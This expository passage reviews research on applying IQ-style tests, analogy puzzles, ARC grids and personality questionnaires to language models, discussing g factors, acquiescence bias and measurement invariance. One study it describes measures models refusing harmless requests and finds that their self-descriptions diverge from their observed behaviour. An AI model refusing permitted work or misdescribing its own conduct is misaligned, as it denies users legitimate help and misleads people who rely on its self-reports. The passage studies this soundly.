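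The model also explains how a puzzle that no school teaches can predict school grades. If g correlates with grades at 0.5, a puzzle test with a g loading of 0.8 will correlate with grades at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, provided the specific part of the test is unrelated to grades. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* describes research on two large American datasets in which g accounted for much of the power of ability tests to predict school grades. More specific abilities often added no predictive power, but mathematical knowledge added some.

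Psychologists disagree about whether g is something real in the head. Freiesleben notes that most at least accept it as a coherent summary of the correlations. An employer who tests people can ignore that dispute, because the correlations hold among people either way. For a machine, someone would have to show that its puzzle score reflects something general that also affects how well it does other work.

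### Fifty runs of one model

Many IQ tests use matrix items. The test-taker sees a grid of figures with one missing, works out the rules for the rows and columns, and chooses the figure that completes the grid. Maxim Lott, a writer who ranks language models by their scores on such tests, concluded that AI systems had reached human-level IQs and that the world would probably change a lot soon.

The blogger Crémieux tried to check that inference in *Nonhuman Intelligence*, using 26 matrix items from an earlier study of people. A model with a single general factor fitted the human answers very well. Crémieux gave typed descriptions of the items to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus fifty times and tried to fit the same model to its answers. This was impossible because a factor model explains why some test-takers score higher than others, and Claude gave nearly the same answers every time.

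This result is weaker than it may seem because, as Crémieux recognised, fifty runs of one model are more like one person taking a test fifty times than like fifty people. Testing one person repeatedly can't reveal g, so researchers need many different models to look for a general factor among machines.

Crémieux's other comparison is more informative. It compares the percentage of correct answers to each item in Claude's fifty runs with the percentages in four groups of people who had received different amounts of training in the rules. Mostly the same items were hard for all four groups, but Claude's successes and failures were essentially unrelated to theirs. One possible reason was that Claude read descriptions while the people looked at pictures, so Crémieux also gave the descriptions to 36 people recruited on Discord. Their results resembled those of the other people and had a correlation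 of −0.08 with Claude's.

With only 26 items, a correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.45 to 0.32. The data therefore rule out close agreement between Claude and people, but not modest agreement. Even so, the mismatch makes a total score hard to interpret. If a person solves the hardest third of a matrix test, an examiner can safely assume they could also solve the easiest third. The meaning of an IQ score depends partly on that assumption, which fails for a test-taker who finds different items hard.

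Claude 3 Opus is a 2024 model, far behind current ones, so its results are weak evidence of how they would do on matrix items. But *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar mismatch on a different kind of task. It gave 54 freely downloadable language models text versions of 13 standard psychology experiments. In one that involved repeating lists of digits, people correctly repeated three digits backwards 96% of the time but nine digits forwards only 33% of the time. The models got 61% of the short backward lists right and 75% of the long forward ones. The digits were still in the models' input when they answered, so the task didn't test their memory, and a "digit span" score would measure something else in them.

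### When people retake a test

Crémieux also uses a hypothetical example that does not involve Claude. One group takes a test normally, and another sees the answer key first. The second group's scores will reflect memory more than intelligence, so they will predict whatever memory predicts.

Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, found a milder version of this among 941 real candidates. The test worked as intended on the first attempt, but retest scores reflected g less and memory more, and no longer predicted later performance. The change appeared both between the same candidates' first and second attempts and between first-time and repeat candidates. According to Crémieux, the candidates were applying to study medicine, and only their initial scores predicted their average grades over three years.

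The retest study matters to both sides of the dispute about AI because it shows that calibrating a test on people is not enough to keep its scores meaningful, even when every candidate is human. The scores lost their meaning because the candidates changed how they arrived at their answers, which the tracking view was supposed to let examiners ignore. Their marks depended more on memory, which did not help them in their later studies.

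The study doesn't show that Claude or any other model relied on memory, because a model may never have seen a particular set of matrices. To test whether a model relies on memory, researchers need new problems that require the same reasoning but look unlike anything in the training data. Such problems were central to a long dispute about analogies.

### Analogies in a strange alphabet

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, without any training for the task. They compared it with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Some of the problems used strings of letters, a format Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. Others were "digit matrices", which the psychologists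 modelled on matrix items in IQ tests.

In the letter problems, a language model might continue "i j k" correctly without any grasp of the analogy, because the ordinary alphabet appears so often in its training data. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), therefore wrote versions with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), did this more systematically. They moved between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order each time.

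The table gives an item of each kind. The symbol item is made up for illustration, and the others come from the studies.

| Kind of item | Problem | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Shuffled alphabet, with first half x y l k w b f z t n j r q and second half a h v g m u o p d i c s e | b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ? | p d i s |
| The same shuffled alphabet, in steps of two | q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ? | k w b t |
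| Symbols in the order % & @ # ! | % & @ → % & #; & @ # → ? | & @ ! |
| Digit matrix | 2 5 6 / 5 6 2 / 6 2 ? | 5 |

Lewis and Mitchell tested 263 people and three OpenAI models. Averaged over all the alphabets, people answered 75% of the simplest letter problems correctly, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with unfamiliar ones and worst with symbols. On the most complicated problems, the difference was small because people and models both did badly, with people scoring 26% and GPT-4 about 20%.

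On the digit matrices, GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, going from 81% to 79%. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, its accuracy fell to 48%, even though it could say where the gap was. People's accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. A likely explanation is that a model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, which is what language models learn to do, but can't fill an earlier gap that way. People can use the same reasoning wherever the gap is.

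### Was counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that problems with a shuffled alphabet require converting letters into positions in a list, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. The models might therefore have failed because they had trouble counting rather than because they couldn't make analogies.

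Researchers gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code while solving letter analogy problems. Without being told to, it used code to look up each letter's position, and its accuracy rose to roughly the human level. It solved 40 of 60 problems in which the letters advanced in steps of one, and 30 of 60 in steps of two. Its results were almost the same on a newly shuffled alphabet, so it can't have been remembering published answers.

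Its errors also support the explanation. In nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence in steps of two, it assumed a step of one without using code to check, and got the answer wrong. In the other problem, it checked the step size and got the answer right.

Lewis and Mitchell disagreed, pointing out that a solver can answer the shuffled item in the table without knowing that b is the sixth letter, as long as they understand what "next" means in the new alphabet. They had also tested the models on this directly, and GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, even for letters that had moved. They added that Hofstadter's letter problems were never meant to involve arithmetic, so a solution that subtracts one position from another misses their purpose.

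Millière and Rathkopf mostly side with Webb and colleagues. They argue that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take through the alphabet, but that this takes little effort because they can look back at the list. It is much harder for a language model that can't use code or write out its reasoning.

Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code normally reasoned at length first. The two versions therefore differed in more than the ability to count, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. That would still support the view that GPT-4 could make analogies, but counting would explain less of the improvement.

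### Newer models on the same problems

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the 1,200 shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues had used.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
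| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The best language models can now handle an unfamiliar alphabet. People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on problems in steps of two. Four of the five models scored well above that, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. Even at its lowest reasoning effort, it solved 89.3% of the problems in steps of one.

This result doesn't settle whether GPT-4 could make analogies in 2023, because GPT-5.4 is a different system with different training. It also doesn't settle the argument about counting, because Long and colleagues do not say whether the models could run code. They used only one alphabet, which had been public for about three years, so a model could have memorized the answers. But if one had, more of the other models probably would have too, and their scores were well below perfect.

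Results vary widely between types of problem. In one type, the solver has to correct a wrong letter in a sequence. On problems with steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of this type but 63% overall. The low score could be due to the marking rather than the lack of a particular ability. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4, when using code, got all ten problems of this type wrong, but that each answer followed a rule that fitted the example.

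An answer marked wrong on an analogy puzzle can still follow a valid rule. In one problem, which uses a shuffled alphabet, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives h a q r j. Valid alternative rules explained 46% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so their scores measure whether the test-taker chose the designers' rule as well as skill at analogy.

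### Correct grids and the rules behind them

A solver can also get the intended answer from an unintended rule. This matters for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019 to compare the general intelligence of people and machines fairly. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at high effort, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

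Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined whether models solved such tasks with the concepts Chollet had in mind. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid, as people had done in an earlier study.

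The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with a number for each colour, while people saw pictures. When it could run code, o3 got 76% of the grids right, and people got 73%, so the two look about equal on accuracy alone.

The rules that people and Claude gave were less alike. In one task, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row, and a typical person gave that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This fits all the examples and happened to produce the correct grid, but it depends on the numbers that stand for the colours, which the designers chose arbitrarily.

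About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was either unintended, like this one, or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's account of the same research, reports that the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. But Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of people's rules, because people had written something unclear or nothing useful. People gave a clearly intended rule for only about 74% of their correct grids if the unclassified rules count against them, and about 91% if those rules are left out.

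The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain for three reasons. Nobody has given people the grids as numbers, and people might also find numerical shortcuts if they saw them that way. Classifying the rules took judgement, although pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. And when the models tried the same tasks three times, only about 55% of their rules received the same classification every time, so a single rule is better evidence about that attempt than about the model in general.

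A model's stated rule might also be an after-the-fact explanation rather than the rule it used. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where both were wrong. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models produced their grids.

Whether an unintended rule matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. The objection to such rules is that they should fail more easily. Claude's rule would give a different answer if someone assigned different numbers to the colours, while the rule about the middle would still work. Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules incorrect, and it would be chauvinism to mark a machine down merely for using numbers instead of objects. They also report preliminary experiments in which models did seem to depend on the standard numbering in ARC itself.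 On this evidence, ARC scores partly track skill with one particular encoding.

Accuracy overestimated the ability the test was meant to measure when the tasks were given as numbers, but underestimated it when the same models saw the same tasks as pictures. With pictures, o3 got only 29% of the grids right, even with code, but stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks. Gemini got 6% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, so they could score low on tasks they had understood.

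A newer version makes lucky answers less likely. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate 1,600 new tasks for the same concepts, with ten test grids each. The best open-weight model tested (one that anyone can download) got 63% of the grids right. No model got all ten grids right in more than 24% of the tasks.

The second figure is low partly because a model completes a task only if it gets all ten grids right. A model that always understood the rule but slipped on one grid in ten would complete only 35% of the tasks (0.9¹⁰). A model that had a 63% chance on every grid, whatever the task, would complete only about 1%. The real results lie between these cases, as one would expect if models often find a rule that works but apply it unreliably, or find one that works for most grids.

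Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represented the tasks internally. Tasks that involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, had similar representations, but tasks that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", often did not. The models seem to have grouped the tasks more by operation than by the designers' concepts. Those concepts were clear to an independent annotator, who picked the intended one of the 16 for 97% of the tasks.

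### A general factor among models

Crémieux could not look for a general factor in one model. Other researchers have treated each language model as a test-taker, and have found a general factor every time they looked. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it explains 66% of the variation in benchmark scores, more than it usually does in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that this sample had 591 models, and finds that the factor explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

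Ilić and Gignac do not read these figures as evidence that machines have general intelligence, let alone more of it than people, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human IQ test. They also suggest some mundane reasons for the strength of the factor. Fatigue and lapses in concentration during long tests weaken the correlations between people's scores, but they don't affect models.

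A general factor summarises how test-takers differ from one another, but it doesn't explain why they differ. For example, g in the equation for g could be replaced with the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose that skill at chess and skill at translation are unrelated among models trained with the same amount of computation, but that both rise with computation and have a loading of 0.8 on it. Across models trained with different amounts, the two skills will then correlate at 0.64. A statistician will find a strong general factor, although nothing inside any one model connects chess with translation.

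People do not differ a thousandfold in how many brain cells they have or how much they have read, as models do in size and training data, so differences that large cannot be what produces g in people. The same pattern of correlations can therefore have different causes in people and in models, and a prediction that depends on the cause will not carry over from one to the other. For example, if a developer trains a model specifically on matrix puzzles, its score will rise without the extra size that made high scores go with other skills.

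Hou and colleagues could examine size directly because the developers of their 54 models had published it. The strongest common dimension in the scores accounted for 39% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. After they removed the effect of size from every task, the strongest remaining dimension still accounted for 27%. Size therefore explains much, but not all, of the general factor. Differences in training quality might explain some of the rest.

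The lower figure of 39% also shows how much the factor depends on what researchers test. Thirteen tasks would produce that figure if every pair correlated at 0.34, whereas the 90% for five benchmarks requires an average correlation of nearly 0.9. Benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science have a lot in common, and developers work hard to raise scores on all of them, but few try to improve results on the psychology experiments that Hou and colleagues used.

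A theory of human abilities also predicts which test scores should correlate beyond what the general factor explains. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, based on the psychological research behind each task. They predicted a model family's score on one task from its general level on the other twelve, then checked whether its scores on tasks in the same group improved the prediction. The error fell by only 3%, well within the range of chance. They also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the groups based on psychology.

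The fact that two tasks are both called tests of working memory is therefore little reason to expect that one of these models will do well on the second if it does well on the first. People may differ from the models in this respect, but the evidence is uncertain. Among 345 people who had taken five of the tasks, tasks in the same group correlated more strongly than tasks in different groups, by 0.16 on average, while the models showed no such difference. But the 95% interval for the gap between people and models runs from −0.10 to 0.37, so the gap could be due to chance.

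Almost all of these models answered without reasoning first, and the study included no closed models, so the leading systems may have a different structure. Results from the n-back task, which asks whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier, hint at this. Models wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. But all three models that could reason before answering were better than people at telling true matches from misleading near-matches.

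The general factor among models still tracks benchmark performance, in that a model that does well on nine benchmarks will probably do well on a tenth. This is useful to a buyer who cares about benchmarks. Researchers have shown that g in people also predicts grades and other results outside the tests, but correlations among benchmarks cannot establish that the models' factor predicts anything beyond benchmarks. In Alaa and colleagues' hospital study, exam scores were a poor guide to which models made good decisions.

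## Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires, unlike IQ tests, have no right answers. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, such as "I worry about things", usually on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many cover the *Big Five* traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and get upset). Researchers give the questionnaires to language models to find out how a model will come across to users, whether it tends to make risky choices, or whether it could stand in for people in surveys.

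The sceptical view is most exact for personality questionnaires. Psychologists have long needed to know whether a questionnaire works the same way for men and women, or for speakers of two languages, and they have a formal condition for this and a standard test for it.

### The formal condition

Sühr and colleagues start from a simple model of how a respondent answers item i:

X_i = a_i + b_i T + e_i

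X_i is the answer to item i, and T is the respondent's level of the trait. The intercept a_i is the average answer when T is 0, the loading b_i is how much the answer changes when T rises by 1, and e_i is noise. A *forward-keyed* item for extraversion, such as "I am extraverted", has a positive loading. A *reverse-keyed* item, such as "I am introverted", has a negative one. On a five-point scale, scorers subtract each reverse-keyed answer from 6 so that a higher number always means more of the trait, then average all the answers.

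In 1993, the psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance. If F is the distribution of answers and g is the respondent's group, then

F(X | T = t, g) = F(X | T = t) for every t and every g

A questionnaire can be invariant even if one country is more extraverted than another, as long as equally extraverted people in both countries answer it alike.

### How factor analysis tests it

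Nobody can observe T, so nobody can check Meredith's condition directly. Factor analysis checks it indirectly, using how answers to different items vary together. If the noise on one item is unrelated to the noise on another, the covariance of the two items is b_i × b_j × Var(T). A trait has no natural unit, so statisticians can set Var(T) to 1 in one group and calculate the loadings from the covariances.

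Suppose three items have covariances of 0.48 (first and second), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.30 (second and third). The first loading is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8, and the others are 0.6 and 0.5. Three items always give loadings that fit exactly, unless the signs of the covariances are inconsistent. Ten items have 45 covariances but only ten loadings, so the model can fail to fit, and the size of the misfit is evidence about whether a single trait underlies the answers.

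To compare two groups, a statistician first checks that the same items belong to the same factors in both. The statistician then forces the loadings to be equal across the groups and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse. If it does, the items do not reflect the trait in the same way in both groups. If it does not, the statistician tests the intercepts the same way, because a group with higher intercepts would score higher at the same level of the trait, and the groups' averages would not be comparable. The strictest version of the test also requires equal noise in both groups.

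Sühr and colleagues accept that no such test can prove that language models lack a personality. It can only show whether the human model of personality explains a machine's answers as well as it explains people's. If it doesn't, they say, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in machines, if machines have personalities at all.

### A model that agrees with everything

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that among people, with T averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected answers to two items are

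"I am extraverted" = 3.2 + 0.8T

"I am introverted" = 2.8 − 0.8T

| Respondent | "I am extraverted" | "I am introverted" | Score after reversing the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with T = 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Person with T = 0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Person with T = −0.25 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model that strongly agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Model that strongly disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |

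Neither model's answers depend on what the items say, so the scores in the last column don't show that the models are slightly less extraverted than the average person. The models' loadings are zero, so T drops out of the equation, and the score is 3.0 only because the two halves of the questionnaire cancel out. Meredith's condition also fails, because people who score 3.0 with T = −0.25 answer around 3 to both items, while these models answer 5 to both or 1 to both.

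A score of 3.0 is also unremarkable for a person. Sühr and colleagues cite a human reference sample whose averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Almost any careless way of answering would therefore produce "no significant difference" between the average model and the average person.

Real models fall between these extremes, so it helps to add a term c for a respondent's general lean towards agreement. It raises both answers, whereas the trait pushes them in opposite directions. Leaving noise aside, the covariance of the two items is now

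Var(c) − 0.64 × Var(T)

If the trait T has a standard deviation of 1 among people and the lean c has one of 0.3, the two items correlate at −0.75. If the standard deviations among models are 0.4 for T and 0.8 for c, the same items correlate at +0.72. The sign of the correlation alone shows whether the trait or the lean accounts for more of the differences between respondents.

### Agreement in real models

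Dorner, Sühr and colleagues (2023), who later co-wrote *Position*, noticed the problem when GPT-4 was new. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models answering a well-known 50-item Big Five questionnaire often agreed with both an item and its opposite. It also reports that the models' answers did not show the five factors that human answers do.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured the effect in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also completed, and put each item to the model in a fresh conversation. For neuroticism, they compared each respondent's average on the 33 forward-keyed items ("I worry about things") with their average on the 27 reverse-keyed ones ("I keep my cool"). The two averages correlated at −0.82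 among people and +0.68 among models. Across all five traits, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models.

Meyer and colleagues also calculated that a directional bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. These percentages follow from the correlations, so they are not further evidence. If the forward and reverse averages vary equally, the correlation is 2p − 1, where p is the bias's share, so a correlation of 0.68 means a share of 84%.

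Five models answered all 300 items with the same number. Excluding these models lowered the correlations but did not make any negative. Among the freely downloadable models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait. The ten commercial models did better. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about double it on openness and extraversion. This suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve, though ten models is a small sample.

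Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias comes simply from training models to please their users.

On an unbalanced questionnaire, such a bias can look like a personality trait. A model that always answers 5 will score 3.8 on a scale with seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, and 2.2 if the proportions are reversed. Meyer and colleagues found that they could change a model's apparent profile in this way by choosing different items. The usual check, which tests whether a scale's items give consistent results, doesn't detect the problem. When every item is forward-keyed, a tendency to agree raises all the answers together and the scale looks reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the share of items on which the trait and the bias push answers in opposite directions almost entirely predicted how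 reliable the models' answers appeared.

Some of these tasks asked for choices instead of self-descriptions, such as picking one of two lotteries. A respondent who likes risk will pick the risky lottery whether it is labelled A or B, but one who prefers the letter B will pick whichever lottery has that label. Replacing self-report with behaviour therefore removes the bias only if the designer also varies the labels.

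### Looking for the human factors

Other researchers have applied factor analysis to the answers themselves. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues compare a single trait's loadings in language model answers with those in human answers, and treat the difference as a failure of invariance.

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared 365 British people with three GPT models on two questionnaires, one about six personality traits and the other about "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each model, varying the randomness of its output. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers about the dark traits were too weakly correlated to have any underlying factor. On the six-trait questionnaire,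 fitting the expected factor structure produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4.

The six-trait model did not fit people's answers well either, scoring 0.75 on a common index where 1 is a perfect fit. The comparison is still informative despite this poor fit, because when Peereboom and colleagues let the data determine the factors, people's answers grouped the items largely as the theory predicts, with one extra factor, while the AI models' answers did not.

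A more serious problem is that 400 questionnaires from one model, like Crémieux's fifty runs of Claude, may amount to one respondent answering many times. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a model as a population and that nobody knows whether this is right.

*Personality Without Persons?* avoids this difficulty by comparing 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in their scores, and four of the five traits were so strongly correlated, at 0.92 or more, that they merged into one. Comparisons of models before and after alignment training, which shapes a model's conduct, suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. If almost every developer trains its models to seem friendly, calm and diligent, these traits will go together in models for a reason unrelated to human personality. *Fingerprinting LLMs through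 Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) similarly found that none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that a questionnaire distinguishes in people.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Models' answers can have a clear structure of their own. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to well-being. For each questionnaire, they scored the models on the main dimension along which their answers differed, then looked for what the 45 scores had in common. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation and the next strongest for 12.0%.

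That is close to the share that a general factor explains in human ability tests, but these questionnaires are supposed to measure quite different things. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the component, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. It ranges from models that endorse statements about dizziness, grief or inner speech to models that reject them. GPT-5.4-Pro was at the rejecting end, far from the ordinary GPT-5.4, so a model's position doesn't depend only on who built it.

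To test this reading, Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human. If the models then disagreed less on an item, their original disagreement on it should have been about themselves. A score built from those items correlated with the component at 0.86. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis also rated 300 items for six properties, including how much inner life each item involves. Items with more inner life were associated with one end of the component, and socially desirable items were associated more strongly with the other. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items followed the component. The component is not simply a tendency to agree, because some items, including ones about loneliness and impulsivity, went against it.

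If a model's answers deny that it has feelings, it will score low on both anxiety and empathy. Both scores result from how the model describes itself. A psychologist would be surprised to see this profile in a person and might look for an explanation in their character.

### Where questionnaires seem to work

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in 2025. According to Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, they gave two Big Five questionnaires to 18 models and used prompts to shape the personality each model displayed. They reported reliable and valid scores for some of the models. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) also found some of the expected structure in five models' answers to a questionnaire about how students manage their learning. Reverse-keyed items loaded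 in the opposite direction from the others, as they should if a model responds to the content of each item.

Models have learned a good deal about how human traits go together. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gave 14 models a person's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict the same person's answers to six others. Across 272 people, the predictions reproduced the pattern of correlations between questionnaires, but the predicted correlations were stronger than the real ones.

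These results can be reconciled with the failures. A prompt that describes a shy person sets T for that conversation. Using many descriptions makes Var(T) large, and the trait can then outweigh the model's tendency to agree. In that case, the questionnaire measures the character the model is playing. It can do so quite well without providing any evidence about how the model behaves when nobody has assigned it a character.

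Even as imitations of people, the models' answers have limits. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian, based on profiles of real employees. The models usually got the direction of relationships right. But on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81, about the same as a statistical method without a language model (0.82), while the same employees' real answers scored 0.89. The models also used less of the scale than people did. A formula fitted to the artificial answers predicted real people's outcomes worse than guessing the average.

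### A questionnaire written for models

All these studies used human traits, so a defender of questionnaires could argue that models describe themselves accurately but were asked about the wrong things. Sühr and colleagues suggest that anxiety may be meaningless for a model and that researchers should look for traits on which models do differ. Contreras tested this idea.

Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers or agreeing too readily with the user, and gave each item to 25 models thirty times. Factor analysis of the answers produced five factors, which had little relation to the Big Five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were almost the same in two halves of the data, and mostly remained when he left out each developer's models in turn. The questionnaire is very good by the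 usual internal checks on consistency, although the five-factor model did not fit the whole set of correlations well.

Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 for the five qualities, and three language models rated all 2,500. The human and machine ratings of a model correlated at 0.51 on average. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

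Noise in the human ratings cannot explain such a low figure, because the ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. People agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but a model's self-description still hardly predicted how many words it wrote.

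With only 25 models, the estimates for single qualities are rough, and a moderate correlation for responsiveness or boldness remains possible. The average is much more certain, and it agrees with another of Contreras's results. He wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible reactions, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendencies. If two ways of asking about one tendency give unrelated results, neither is likely to predict behaviour.

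Contreras thinks that training may shape how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. His results also suggest that using language models as judges can mislead researchers. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against the language models' ratings would have thought it worked. With so few models, though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

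An alternative to self-description is to infer traits from what models do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to features of models' behaviour when they act as agents. To decide how many traits there are, it compares the real data with 500 sets of random numbers and keeps only the factors that are stronger than chance would normally produce. Each model is then scored relative to the other models in the sample. This removes the human reference group, but a model's score will still change if the sample does.

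### Prediction without invariance

Sühr and colleagues call measurement invariance a necessary condition for comparing populations. But a developer who wants to know which of two models will refuse more requests is comparing models with each other, not with people. The developer can use any score that predicts refusals among models, just as the employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example cares only about what the block test predicts. For this purpose, the factor loadings found in humans don't matter, and neither does whether refusing requests is a trait in the human sense.

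Social scientists who compare countries have argued about the same point. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Sokolov showed that only one part of a widely used index of "emancipative values" is invariant across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects the demand for strict invariance. Applying Meredith's condition rigidly would also rule out many comparisons between people, so a failure of invariance between people and machines is less damning by itself than sceptics sometimes suggest.

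Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that bolder claims need more evidence, much as Salaudeen and colleagues do. Someone who uses a model to sort texts may only have to show that it does so accurately and consistently. Someone who describes the model's own behaviour in psychological terms needs evidence that its scores measure what those terms describe. A claim that the model simulates people also requires evidence that its answers match human ones when the format changes, and a claim that it explains human thinking requires evidence about its internal processes.

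On this view, a developer who only wants predictions doesn't need invariance between models and people, but does need scores that are stable and predictive. Questionnaires have mostly failed to meet even this lower requirement. Lin cites a study in which GPT models' preferences in moral dilemmas often reversed when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models with human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately stable when the wording changed, but, as Sühr and colleagues report, the models' ranks on the tests did not match their ranks on related tasks.

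### Exams with right answers

These results are weaker evidence against exams than against questionnaires. A model that strongly agrees with everything gets an average personality score, whereas a model that answers C to every question on a four-option exam gets about 25% and fails. A habit of giving the same answer pulls an exam score towards chance, so it can't explain a score of 90%.

Personality questionnaires and exams also differ in how an answer relates to the attribute being measured. A model that agrees that it is careful has not done anything careful, and Contreras's results show that such a statement may be poor evidence of carefulness. A model that solves an equation has performed the task being tested. It may have remembered the solution or recognised the expected option, as some models did in medicine, so the answer can still mislead about how the model will do on other problems.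 But researchers can test these specific explanations with new questions.

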